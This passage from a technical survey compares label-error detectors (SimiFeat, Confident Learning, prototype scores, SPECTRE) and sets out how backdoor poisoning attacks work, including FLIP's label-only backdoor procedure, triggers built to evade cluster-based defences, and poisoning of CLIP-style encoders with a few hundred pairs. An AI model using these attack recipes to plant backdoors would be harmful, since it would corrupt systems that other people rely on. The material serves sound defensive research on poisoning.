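Wilson's theorem on editing assumed correct labels. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, studied what happens when chance flips some of them. They consider two classes and write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an example with features $x$ is positive. This probability must vary smoothly, which is their version of the premise that neighbours are alike. Positive labels flip with probability $\tau_+$ and negative labels with probability $\tau_-$, wherever the example lies, and the two rates must add up to less than 1. Around $x$, the share of labels that are positive is then

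$$\hat{\eta}(x) = (1-\tau_+-\tau_-)\,\eta(x) + \tau_-.$$

If the flip rates are equal, the noise narrows the majority without reversing it, so $\hat{\eta}$ is above one half exactly where $\eta$ is. Gao and colleagues prove that the $k$-nearest-neighbour vote then approaches the best possible error rate as the data grow, provided that $k$ also grows without limit while becoming an ever smaller fraction of the data.

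Unequal flip rates create a region where the vote is wrong however much data there is. Suppose that 40% of positive labels turn negative and no negative labels change, so $\hat{\eta} = 0.6\eta$. The observed majority is positive only where $\eta$ exceeds 83%, so the vote is wrongly negative where between 50% and 83% of the examples are truly positive. Gao and colleagues correct this by estimating the flip rates and moving the cut-off, which here means accepting "positive" once 30% of the neighbours have that label.

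Checking labels reliably takes more than one neighbour. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a fifth of the predictions from a single neighbour will also be wrong, even if the classes are perfectly separate, and adding data does not help.

Real errors seldom fall at random. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, allow any pattern of corruption and put a condition on its spacing instead. Their theorem covers examples whose more probable class leads by a clear margin, meaning that $\eta$ is at least $\Delta$ away from one half. It also requires that $\eta$ vary smoothly and that the data leave no part of the feature space nearly empty. For $n$ uncorrupted examples in $D$ dimensions, the number of neighbours must satisfy

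$$\frac{K_l}{\Delta^2}\log^2(1/\delta)\log n \;\le\; k \;\le\; K_u \min\{S^D, \Delta^{D/\alpha}\}\, n,$$

where $S$ is the distance between the two closest corrupted examples, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, $\alpha$ now measures the smoothness of $\eta$, and $K_l$ and $K_u$ are constants that depend on the data. When $k$ lies in this range, the vote disagrees with a label exactly when the label is not the more probable class at that point.

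The lower limit gives the vote enough neighbours to average out chance. The upper limit keeps the neighbourhood small compared with the regions where one class dominates and stops corrupted examples from filling a neighbourhood. Two mislabelled near-duplicates make $S$ tiny and can leave no permitted value of $k$. In ten dimensions, halving $S$ can cut the upper limit by a factor of 1,024.

Bahri and colleagues simulated how the spacing of mislabelled points affects accuracy. They drew 100 correctly labelled points from two round clouds, added 100 mislabelled points on a square grid and classified new points by a vote of their ten nearest neighbours. As they packed the grid more tightly, accuracy fell and they needed more correct points to restore it.

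Like Wilson's edit, a vote that meets these conditions still flags correct labels where the classes overlap.

### How detectors compare

In 2022, Zhu, Dong and Liu compared SimiFeat with detectors that learn from the doubtful labels, including Confident Learning. This widely used method trains a classifier, uses its predicted probabilities to estimate how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, and flags the examples whose labels are least plausible given those probabilities. On CIFAR-10 labels from paid online workers, about 16% of which were wrong, the ranking version of SimiFeat reached an F1 of 83%, against 56% for Confident Learning. When every method used features from CLIP, the scores were 87% and 70%. With these features on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the workers' labels were wrong, they were 79% and 68%.

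Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) reran the comparison in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*. They again gave every method CLIP, but retrained the encoder itself for Confident Learning. They also tested these methods:

- TracIn, which flags examples that have a large influence on their own training loss.
- SEMD, a simple classifier on CLIP features followed by Confident Learning.
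- Zero-shot CLIP, which ignores the training labels and matches each image to the phrase "a photo of a" plus a class name.

The "look-alike" errors in the table replace 10% of labels with whichever wrong class a well-trained model rated most likely. The last row shows the score an audit would get by flagging every example, which depends only on the error rates.

| F1 score | CIFAR-10, random 60% | CIFAR-10, look-alike 10% | CIFAR-10, human 17% | CIFAR-100, random 60% | CIFAR-100, look-alike 10% | CIFAR-100, human 40% |
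|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| TracIn | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Confident Learning | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| SEMD | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Flag everything | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The last row matters for interpreting the F1 scores, because flagging every example gives an F1 of 0.75 when 60% of the labels are wrong. Confident Learning scored barely above that on CIFAR-10 and slightly below it on CIFAR-100. Scores from columns with different error rates are therefore not comparable.

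SimiFeat's lead over Confident Learning almost disappeared on human errors. Relative to the trained detectors, it did worst on look-alike errors, as the premise would lead us to expect. If an encoder places crocodiles next to alligators, a crocodile mislabelled as an alligator will have many neighbours with the same label.

Srikanth and colleagues credit most of SimiFeat's performance to CLIP and the repeated image alterations, and less to the neighbour vote, because zero-shot CLIP scored nearly as well. The alterations did add more than 0.065 to SimiFeat's F1 in every test. But the comparison with zero-shot CLIP supports their explanation only for some errors. On look-alike errors, SimiFeat scored 0.17 higher than zero-shot CLIP on both datasets, so the neighbours' labels seem to have helped.

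A more recent comparison uses medical images and a more realistic error rate. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% of the labels at random in four two-class datasets. They compared Confident Learning, a variant of it that gets class probabilities from nearest neighbours, and their own detector, ALED. ALED fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, then flags an example if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under its own. The results below come from DenseNet121, an image model pretrained on other images and then tuned on the corrupted data.

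| Recall / precision | Confident Learning | Nearest-neighbour variant | ALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 42% / 94% | 53% / 80% | 85% / 84% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 29% / 100% | 38% / 92% | 91% / 96% |
| RetinaMNIST (eye images) | 14% / 26% | 23% / 32% | 47% / 32% |
| BreastMNIST (breast scans) | 0% / 0% | 3% / 13% | 7% / 29% |

Using neighbours raised recall on all four datasets, but even at its best the variant missed nearly half of the errors. The recall figures are averages of three runs, and some have standard errors above ten percentage points.

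Much of ALED's advantage comes from where it sets the threshold. Confident Learning often had a similar AUPRC, so it ranked the examples about as well, but it flagged too few of them. For an auditor, choosing how many examples to inspect may matter more than choosing between these detectors. Every method failed on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images and so had only about 27 errors to find. ALED found about two of them.

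### Correct labels that look wrong

Each of these experiments scores a detector against a single correct answer per image, but often there isn't one. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, ask what "mislabelled" should mean when the features don't determine the class. For example, 99% of the examples with certain features might belong to one class and 1% to another. They define a label as wrong if its true probability falls below some threshold, and note that this definition suits overall accuracy better than fairness to under-represented cases.

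In their analysis, a detector's task is easy only in a crowded region where nearly every label is the same. In a crowded region split evenly between two classes, no label is suspicious. In a sparse region, a few matching labels may reflect the true class or just a shortage of data. A few conflicting labels there may also mark a boundary, a real mixture or a mistake.

The audit is most likely to flag correctly labelled examples when they belong to a rare group. Suppose a dataset contains five correctly labelled photographs of an unusual breed of deer, and everything else near them is a horse. With $k = 10$, each photograph's nearest neighbours are the other four deer and six horses, so the audit flags all five, although the dataset has no labelling errors. The same would happen to any isolated group of five or fewer, and with a larger $k$ it would happen to larger groups too.

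George and colleagues point out that the examples of a small class are more likely to be flagged and are often the most useful, because the model has so few others to learn from. One remedy is to select suspects separately within each class, as the SimiFeat ranking does, so that small classes aren't compared with large ones. This does little for an unusual subgroup inside a large class, because the subgroup's members may have the lowest scores in that class and fill its quota of deletions.

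*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces NeighborAgg, which finds the nearest neighbours within each class separately, so even a tiny class is represented. It then learns how to weigh their distances against a classifier's predictions. The version for finding wrong labels sets its threshold to limit the chance of missing an error, but the user has to supply the overall error rate. In a related test of judging which predictions to trust, the classifier's output worked better than the neighbours alone on Adult, a table of census-style records.

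### Mistakes that repeat

The audit can fail in some neighbourhoods without the overall error rate showing it. In the ten-neighbour example with 20% noise, wrong majorities occurred 0.6% of the time. If a careful annotator instead labelled four fifths of the neighbourhoods with a 10% error rate and a confused one labelled the rest with a 60% error rate, the overall rate would still be 20%, but about 13% of neighbourhoods would have a wrong majority, nearly all of them labelled by the confused annotator. In those neighbourhoods, the audit would tend to keep the wrong labels and flag the right ones.

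Automatic labelling rules can produce this pattern on a large scale. George and colleagues' benchmark contains 19 text and tabular datasets with rule-made labels, 3% to 50% of which are wrong. They expect the errors to concentrate where the rules fit poorly or contradict one another, and they consider this kind of noise more realistic and harder to handle than random label flips.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) audits labels made by a single rule in a dataset of 870,514 apps. The rule labels an app "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a second observation, and "stable" if it was still there. A model trained on these labels is supposed to predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its policies. But some developers withdraw their own apps, and some spam survives because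 nobody has caught it yet. A family of similar spam apps that all survived would pass a neighbourhood check because their labels would agree.

With five neighbours, the check flagged 232,125 apps, or 27%, and it flagged a similar proportion with 10, 20 or 50. Deleting the flagged apps from the training data slightly lowered the model's AUROC, from 0.791 to 0.785. Deleting only the apps that two other detectors had also flagged brought no improvement either.

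One explanation is that most of the flagged labels were right. An AUROC of 0.79 means the features separate the two classes only moderately well, so neighbours would often disagree even if every label were correct. As further evidence of bad labels, Dobles Montalvan and colleagues report that a model trained only on the flagged apps got an AUROC of 0.36, worse than guessing. This isn't strong evidence, because the check selects apps whose labels contradict those of similar apps. A model trained only on those apps will tend to learn the relationship between features and labels backwards, whether the labels are wrong or just unusual.

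The lower score doesn't prove that the deletions were a mistake either, because the test labels come from the same rule. If the rule mislabels the same sort of app in both sets, a model's correct predictions for those apps would count as errors. Zhu, Dong and Liu had cleaner test labels when they applied SimiFeat to Clothing1M, a set of a million web images of clothes with unreliable labels. Deleting 30% of the training images raised the best accuracy from 70.3% to 72.5%.

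The most useful evidence for Google Play comes from outside the dataset. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues examined removed apps that two security scanners, VirusTotal and Quark Engine, had independently rated risky. Flagged apps were under-represented among them, falling to 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest test. The scanners' ratings did not similarly support the flags on "stable" apps once the comparison accounted for app age.

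## Which measure of similarity can be trusted

SimiFeat compares images using an encoder that was not trained on the labels being checked. Many defences against poisoning instead use the features of a model trained on the suspect dataset. This violates the second premise, that similarity does not depend on the labels being checked. A frozen public encoder satisfies that premise, but the attacker may have been able to poison its training data.

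### How training hides a wrong label

An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers $h$, its features. The last layer then gives each class $c$ a score $w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights for that class, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$. Training reduces a penalty, $-\log p_{\tilde{y}}$, for giving a low probability to the label $\tilde{y}$ that the picture carries. The penalty falls fastest if the features move in the direction

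$$w_{\tilde{y}} - \sum_c p_c w_c.$$

Suppose a photograph of a truck has the label "deer", and the network gives the other eight classes a probability of almost zero. Training then pushes the photograph's features in the direction $(1-p_{\text{deer}})(w_{\text{deer}} - w_{\text{truck}})$, away from the trucks and towards the deer. The push is strongest when the network is confident that the picture shows a truck. Training can change the features only by adjusting the earlier layers, which it does until the features fit the labels. A modern network has enough capacity to do this for nearly every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

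By the end of training, the network scores the flipped truck higher as a deer than as a truck. The features of flipped trucks tend to merge with those of real deer, although they could stay some distance away, since they only have to be on the deer side of a boundary. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) plotted the features of a network trained on flipped labels and found that the flipped examples had begun to mix with the class given by their new labels. A neighbour check on such features compares a flipped truck with real deer, so the labels agree.

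### FLIP, a backdoor made of labels

The flips in that plot came from FLIP, the attack that Jha and colleagues introduced in the same paper. FLIP plants a backdoor without altering any training image. The attacker adds the trigger only after training, to the images they want the model to misclassify. This is difficult because the model must learn to respond to a pattern that never appears in its training data.

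The attacker solves this in three steps.

1. Train an "expert" network on an ordinary backdoored dataset, in which pictures of trucks carry the trigger and the label "deer". Save copies of its parameters along the way.
2. Search for labels that would push a network in the same direction using only clean images. Start from a saved set of parameters $\theta_k$ and take one training step on a batch that includes triggered images, which gives $\theta_{k+1}$. Go back to $\theta_k$ and take one step on the same batch with clean images and adjustable labels, which gives $\phi_{k+1}$. Then adjust the labels to reduce
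$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$
A value of zero would mean that the labels alone had exactly the same effect as the triggered images.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 70% deer and 30% truck. Rank the images by how strongly the mixture favours a wrong class over the right one, and flip the labels of the top $m$.

Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The table compares FLIP's attack success rate with that of relabelling randomly chosen trucks as "deer".

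| Labels flipped | FLIP | Random trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 23.0% |

With 1,500 flips, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. An owner could easily put that down to careless annotators.

Choosing the trucks that most resemble the trigger worked little better than choosing at random (32.0% with 1,500 flips), so FLIP's choices depend on something less obvious than resemblance. Jha and colleagues suggest that there may be an intrinsic relationship between certain flipped images and the trigger, because the labels also work on networks that the attacker did not plan for. Labels designed for ResNet-32 gave a 98% success rate on the larger ResNet-18, but only 40% when the victim trained just a new last layer on a large pretrained model. The attack also needs most of the training images. An attacker with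 40% of them reached a 74% success rate, and one with 20% reached only 22%. A trigger that changed three pixels reached only about 30%, even with 1,500 flips.

FLIP is a demanding but fair test for a label audit. It leaves the images untouched and gives some of them wrong labels, so an audit with a good measure of similarity has real errors to find.

### Swapping the feature space

Dey and Islam used FLIP to test whether audits of this kind fail because of the score they compute or the features they compute it on. They kept the poisoned labels and the scores fixed and changed only the features. Each dataset had 1,500 flipped labels. In one, the attacker wanted triggered trucks classified as deer, and in another, triggered dogs classified as cats.

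They took features from four networks:

- the victim, a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels;
- the same architecture trained on the original, correct labels;
- a small version of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels and which they left unchanged;
- a larger version of DINOv2, also unchanged.

On the dog-to-cat flips, the disagreement score with $k = 20$ had an AUROC of 0.546 on the victim's features, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.967 on features from the small DINOv2 and to 0.995 on features from the network trained on correct labels.

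They also tested a *prototype* score, which compares each example with the average of each class instead of with its neighbours. If $f_i$ is the feature list of example $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_c$ is the average of the features with label $c$, scaled in the same way, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_c f_i \cdot \mu_c - f_i \cdot \mu_{\tilde{y}_i}.$$

It is zero when an example's own label fits best and grows as some other class fits better. Flipped labels distort the class averages, so the version below recomputes each average after dropping the 20% of examples in that class furthest from it. The table gives the AUPRC, which would be 0.03 for random guessing.

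| | Victim's features | Correct-label network | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Prototype, truck to deer | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Disagreement, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Prototype, dog to cat | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The prototype score and the neighbour check both do badly on the victim's features, so the choice between them makes almost no difference there. Changing the features improves both greatly. With good features, the prototype score does much better than the neighbour check on both pairs.

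Even on DINOv2, the neighbour check deletes a lot of good data. In the truck-to-deer case, the rule "delete everything above 0.5" removed 2,981 images and caught 91% of the flips, but only a little under half of the deleted images were poisoned. In the dog-to-cat case, it removed 2,728 images, about 1,700 of them correctly labelled, and caught 68% of the flips. Dogs and cats look more alike than trucks and deer, so the first premise is weaker for them.

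### What the correct-label network proves

Dey and Islam conclude that fitting the poisoned labels damages a classifier's features. As a control, they used a network with the same architecture, trained on the same images with correct labels. Its features were excellent at revealing wrong labels, so classifier features are not inherently bad at this task.

That conclusion seems right, but the control's near-perfect scores exaggerate how good a classifier's features can be. The control was trained on the correct label of every image in the audit, so its features group the images by those labels, just as the victim's features group them by the poisoned ones. Dey and Islam did not test a more informative control, a network trained on correct labels for *different* images. They also did not split the poisoned dataset in two and audit each half with a network trained on the other, which would be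 another useful comparison. With that split, a flipped label could not directly shape the features of its own image, although flips in one half could still cause the network to confuse trucks with deer in the other.

Ranking the examples by the victim model's loss on each one after training takes less computation than using the model's features. It also worked better, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog-to-cat flips. However, an audit using this ranking would have had to delete 29,393 good images to catch 90% of the dog-to-cat flips, and 14,382 to catch 90% of the truck-to-deer flips.

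Reading features from a frozen encoder is also fairly quick. Running the small DINOv2 over the whole dataset took 8% as long as training the victim model once. Defences that use the victim's features need a complete extra training run before they can score any examples.

### SPECTRE and the price of not knowing the class

Some defences do find FLIP's poison in the victim's features. They look for a group that stands apart among all the examples with one label, rather than comparing examples with their labels. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the examples that lie far out along it. *SPECTRE* refines this by first estimating how the genuine examples of a class vary, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much, and then rescaling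 the features so that unusual variation is easier to see.

When Jha and colleagues tested all three defences against 1,500 labels flipped by FLIP, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time after activation clustering and 79% after spectral signatures, but only 1.7% after SPECTRE, which they recommend to practitioners. The trucks with flipped labels had merged with the deer in a two-dimensional plot, but such a plot omits most of the directions in which SPECTRE can search for a difference.

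Dey and Islam reproduced SPECTRE's result and reported how many images it deleted. SPECTRE was designed to set the number of deletions based on the number of poisoned examples, which a defender doesn't know. Given a fixed budget of 20% of every class instead, it deleted 10,000 images and cut the attack success rate to about 1%. The prototype audit on the small DINOv2 deleted 2,981 images and cut the rate to 0.2%. On the harder dog-to-cat attack, which succeeded 95% of the time without a defence, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and cut the rate to 51%, while the prototype audit deleted 2,728 and cut it to 24%.

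The next table shows how many good images each method destroys in order to catch at least 90% of the flips.

| | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype score on small DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE on victim's features | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering on victim's features | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures on victim's features | 11,145 | never reaches 90% |

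"Never" means that the method still missed more than 10% of the flips after deleting half of every class.

These figures make SPECTRE look worse at detecting poison than it is. Of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack, 1,209 had the label "deer". A fifth of the images with that label is only about 1,200, so roughly 8,800 of SPECTRE's 10,000 deletions came from the other nine classes, which contained fewer than 300 flips between them. Most of the good images it deleted were lost because the target class was unknown. Dey and Islam acknowledge this, and when they gave SPECTRE the target class in the dog-to-cat case, it caught 83% of the flips and deleted 1,739 good images, roughly competitive with the prototype audit.

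The prototype audit isn't given the class either, but its scores are comparable across classes, so one threshold works for the whole dataset. SPECTRE fits a separate model to each class, and its scores are hard to compare between classes. The prototype audit's advantage here doesn't come from DINOv2. However, its threshold depends partly on outside information. Dey and Islam deleted as many images as the neighbour check had flagged, and the 90% comparison uses the true list of flips to set the cut-off.

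Better features do not help every method. In the dog-to-cat case, activation clustering ranked the flips inside the target class with an AUROC of 0.903 on the victim's features and 0.122 on DINOv2, far worse than guessing. The victim had learned to respond to the trigger, and that response created the cluster the method needs. DINOv2 had not learned this response, so the images labelled "cat" split into two nearly equal clusters, 47.7% and 52.3%, and the method apparently flagged the wrong one. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar difficulty when a model owner trains only a new last layer on a fixed encoder. The resulting features are a linear transformation of the encoder's output, which makes poisoned and clean examples harder to tell apart. The advice to use independent features therefore applies to audits that compare an example with its label.

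### How far the experiment reaches

These results come from one dataset, one victim architecture and one proportion of flipped labels, and only one trigger worked. Dey and Islam tried a small patch that had given Jha and colleagues a 99.9% success rate, but their attack succeeded only 32% of the time, probably because they placed the patch in one corner of the image instead of all four.

The more serious limit is that DINOv2 was trained on web images of objects like those in CIFAR-10, though not on the dataset's training labels. With no further training, a nearest-neighbour vote using its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Dey and Islam point out that useful neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection, none of which they tested. The earlier results on look-alike classes suggest that an encoder that can't distinguish two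 classes will be of little use for checking labels between them, however independent it is.

An auditor with unusual images could train an encoder on those images alone, without using their labels. An attacker who controls only the labels could not influence the encoder, but one who supplies images still could.

### Poison designed to blend in

Defences that look for a separate cluster assume *latent separability*, meaning that a model trained on poisoned data will represent the poisoned and clean examples of a class differently enough to separate them. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this holds for six earlier attacks, all of which put triggers on training images, and then designed two attacks to break it.

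They offer two explanations for the separation. A backdoored model may learn a response to the trigger so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut, "if the patch is there, answer deer", without using the rest of the image. Their attacks make both the strong response and the shortcut harder to learn.

The attacker puts triggers on pictures from every class but relabels only some of them as the target class, leaving the rest with their correct labels. A model that fits all of these pictures can't rely on the trigger alone, so the features of the poisoned examples become a mixture of the trigger and the rest of the image. This alone would weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint, incomplete triggers in the training data and a full-strength one when attacking the finished model. In one version, the training trigger is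 a faint picture blended into the image. It is cut into 16 pieces, and each poisoned example gets a random half of them. Varying the pieces also scatters the poisoned examples, so they are less likely to form a cluster.

Each attack relabelled 150 CIFAR-10 images, 0.3% of the training set, and added triggers to another 150 or 300 that kept their correct labels. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the relabelled poison in each of the six earlier attacks, but only 6.9% in the blended version of the new attack and none in the small-patch version. After cleaning and retraining, these two versions still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time, respectively.

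Both parts of the design are necessary. Without the correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison and the blended attack's success rate fell to 9%. Without the weak and varied triggers, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time before any defence. The method also stops working well if the attacker relabels too many images. With 1,000 relabelled images, the trigger becomes so common that the model learns a strong response to it anyway, and the defences start to catch it.

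Qi and colleagues did not test a neighbour check, but one that used the victim model's features would have trouble whether the poisoned examples blended in with real deer or formed their own cluster. Their neighbours would be real deer in the first case and other poisoned examples in the second, all labelled "deer". With a frozen encoder's features, a truck with a faint trigger would probably still be among the trucks, and its wrong label would stand out.

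Some new detectors still use the victim's features. *SCR* (2026) trains a classifier on the suspect data and uses trusted clean images to estimate what each example's features would have been without poisoning. It then looks for consistent patterns in the difference between the actual and estimated features. This might recover information that the victim's features obscure, but it requires trusted data, which Dey and Islam's defender doesn't have.

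### When the encoder has been poisoned

A frozen encoder is independent of the labels under test, but its own training images usually come from the web. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that an attacker needs little access to such data to poison an encoder.

The attack targeted models of the same kind as CLIP, which train an image encoder and a text encoder together. *Contrastive* training adjusts both so that an image and its own caption get similar lists of numbers, while an image and another image's caption get dissimilar ones. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a small patch to various images and pairs them with captions that mention a chosen class, such as "basketball". The model can fit these pairs by moving the encodings of the patched images towards those of the basketball captions, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving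 the encodings of the captions towards those of the images. Using many different captions makes the first way easier, because the model can learn one response to the patch instead of changing how it encodes every caption.

When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million image–caption pairs (0.01%) and used the model as a classifier, the patch worked about half the time. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, report that such attacks succeed almost 100% of the time at the same poisoning rate. When Carlini and Terzis instead tried to make the model misclassify one particular image, three poisoned pairs were enough to succeed 40% of the time.

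The effect of poisoning on similarity matters more for an audit. In Carlini and Terzis's model, two random images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but after poisoning, two images with the attacker's patch had a similarity of 0.78, whatever else they showed. An attacker who can put this patch on images in the audited dataset can therefore choose their neighbours.

Suppose the attacker adds 25 different photographs of trucks to a dataset, each with the patch and the label "deer". On a clean encoder they would be scattered among the other trucks, so most of their neighbours would have a different label. On the poisoned encoder each one's 20 nearest neighbours are probably other patched trucks, all labelled "deer", so the disagreement score drops to zero without the attacker having to make the photographs look alike. Carlini and Terzis did not run an audit, so this is an inference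 from the similarities they report, and it holds unless ordinary trucks are even closer to one another.

The same trick would not help FLIP, because FLIP does not alter the training images and so leaves no patch for the encoder to respond to. The attacker would have to poison the encoder separately for each image whose label was flipped. At three poisoned pairs per image, 1,500 flips would take 4,500 pairs, and at a 40% success rate most of the images' embeddings would stay where they were. This crude estimate suggests that the threat is greatest when one attacker can alter images in both datasets.

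A large training set or a large model does not protect an encoder from poisoning. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. Models with a million parameters resisted the attack, while models with 30 million were consistently vulnerable. The attack did not measurably reduce accuracy on normal pictures, so testing an encoder on them would not reveal the backdoor.

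Encoders that learn from images without captions are vulnerable too. They typically learn by treating two altered views of one picture as a match. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes how the PoisonedEncoder attack exploits this by splicing images of the target class onto the image the attacker wants to move towards that class. If one view shows the first part and the other shows the second, training pulls their representations together. CorruptEncoder, a later attack, splices in single objects instead of whole images and is more successful. Neither attack requires control over training. DINOv2 is trained differently, so these results do not show how easily it could be poisoned.

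An auditor who downloads an encoder cannot easily rule this out. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that several existing detectors need the encoder's original training data, which is often unavailable for third-party models. It proposes a detector that needs no such data and examines images one at a time while the encoder is in use.

### Choosing an encoder the attacker could not reach

One response is to use an old encoder, trained before the attacker could have interfered. This works if the auditor knows when the attack began, but in practice people often assume the date. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence for CLIP-like models, acknowledges that poisoning web datasets is practical, yet treats its own copy of a web dataset, downloaded in January 2022, as clean. The download date is the relevant one because the expired-domain attack can corrupt an old list of addresses at any time until somebody fetches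 the images. An old encoder may also be poor at recognising things that have appeared since it was trained.

The feature extractor can also be trained on curated data. *SAGE* (2026) trains its extractor only on CIFAR-100, a fixed academic dataset, and keeps it frozen while checking a different dataset. An attacker who can only publish web pages therefore can't tamper with the extractor's training data. The stated reasons are technical, however, since *SAGE* measures cosine similarity and pretrained models are optimised for a different use. *SAGE* also relies on a small set of examples already verified as poisoned or clean, and spreads those verdicts to similar examples, much as label propagation spreads class labels. An encoder trained on a small curated dataset learns less about the world, so it will probably confuse more classes than DINOv2 does.

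A third option is to use several encoders. If two encoders each had a 5% chance of being poisoned, and those chances were independent, both would be poisoned only 0.25% of the time. But encoders trained on the same web scrape would share any poison in it, and the probability that both are poisoned could be close to 5%. Two sizes of DINOv2 are a poor choice for the same reason. Encoders from different organisations are better if their training data differs.

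The audit also needs a rule for when the encoders disagree. If one encoder is poisoned, it will not flag the attacker's examples, so deleting only what both flag is no safer than using the poisoned encoder alone. Deleting what either flags avoids this problem but removes more good data. If each encoder wrongly flags 4% of the good examples, this rule removes between 4% and 8% of them, depending on how much the two sets overlap. With three encoders, the audit could delete what at least two flag, which would tolerate one poisoned encoder.

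These replies protect against an attacker who changes the encoder, but do little against one who studies it without changing it. Anyone can download DINOv2 and look for images that it places near the wrong class. Dey and Islam tested this by giving the attacker both their encoder and their scoring code, and nearly all the flips then got past the prototype audit on the dog-to-cat pair. They did not let the attacker poison the encoder as well, and they ran each encoder separately, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding a second encoder would help.

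## Which kinds of poisoned example disagree with their neighbours

FLIP's poisoned examples carry wrong labels, but other attacks leave every label correct. The disagreement score only compares an example's label with those of its neighbours. A truck labelled "deer" that lies among correctly labelled trucks scores high, whether a careless annotator or an attacker chose the label. If the neighbours carry the same label as the example, the score is low, even if an attacker has altered every pixel. Whether an audit will catch a kind of poison therefore depends on where the poisoned examples lie and which labels surround them.

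### Four kinds of poison

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify trucks as deer. Four common methods add different images to the training set, but every poisoned image has the label "deer".

The simplest way to poison an example is to flip its label, for instance by labelling a photograph of a truck as a deer. Dey and Islam found that an independent encoder such as DINOv2 still places the photograph among other trucks, while a model trained on the flipped labels places it among deer.

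In the standard backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a trigger on a picture of a truck and relabels it. An independent encoder has not learned to respond to the trigger, so it should still place the picture among the trucks, whose label now differs from its own. The trigger can also be slight. The wave pattern that Dey and Islam used changes 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but by at most 6 of 255 brightness levels. Their corner patch changes only 9 pixels, though by as much as 199 levels. If every poisoned truck carried the same large banner, an encoder trained on web images might group the trucks by banner, and each would then have other poisoned trucks as neighbours. In the poisoned model's own feature space, this can happen even with small triggers, because the standard attacks that Qi and colleagues examined separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

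A *feature-collision* poison might start from a correctly labelled photograph of a deer. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that a particular feature extractor gives the photograph nearly the same features as a chosen image of a truck, though a person still sees a deer. In that extractor's space, the poison lies among trucks and its label disagrees with theirs. In an unrelated encoder's space, it probably stays among the deer, because the attacker designed the changes for a different network. A neighbourhood check that uses an independent encoder may therefore miss this kind of poison, even though the same independence helps it detect flipped labels.

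A clean-label backdoor also uses real images of deer, but the attacker adds a trigger to them. The model learns to associate the trigger with deer, so it then classifies a truck with the trigger as a deer. Nothing in this method pushes the poisoned images away from other deer images. According to *SAGE*, an attack called Narcissus searches for a trigger that drives images strongly towards the chosen class, so a network may represent the poisoned deer as more typical of the class than ordinary deer.

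The table shows where each kind of poisoned example lies and whether its label agrees with those of its neighbours. It also marks whether each entry is based on an experiment or on reasoning from how the attack works.

| Poison, labelled "deer" | Independent encoder | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Truck with a flipped label | Among trucks, disagrees (experiment) | Among deer, agrees (experiment) |
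| Truck with a trigger and a new label | Among trucks, disagrees (reasoning) | Apart from clean images (experiment), among other poison, agrees (reasoning) |
| Deer altered to collide with a truck | Among deer, agrees (reasoning) | If the features stay fixed: among trucks, disagrees (experiment). If they are retrained: among deer, agrees (reasoning) |
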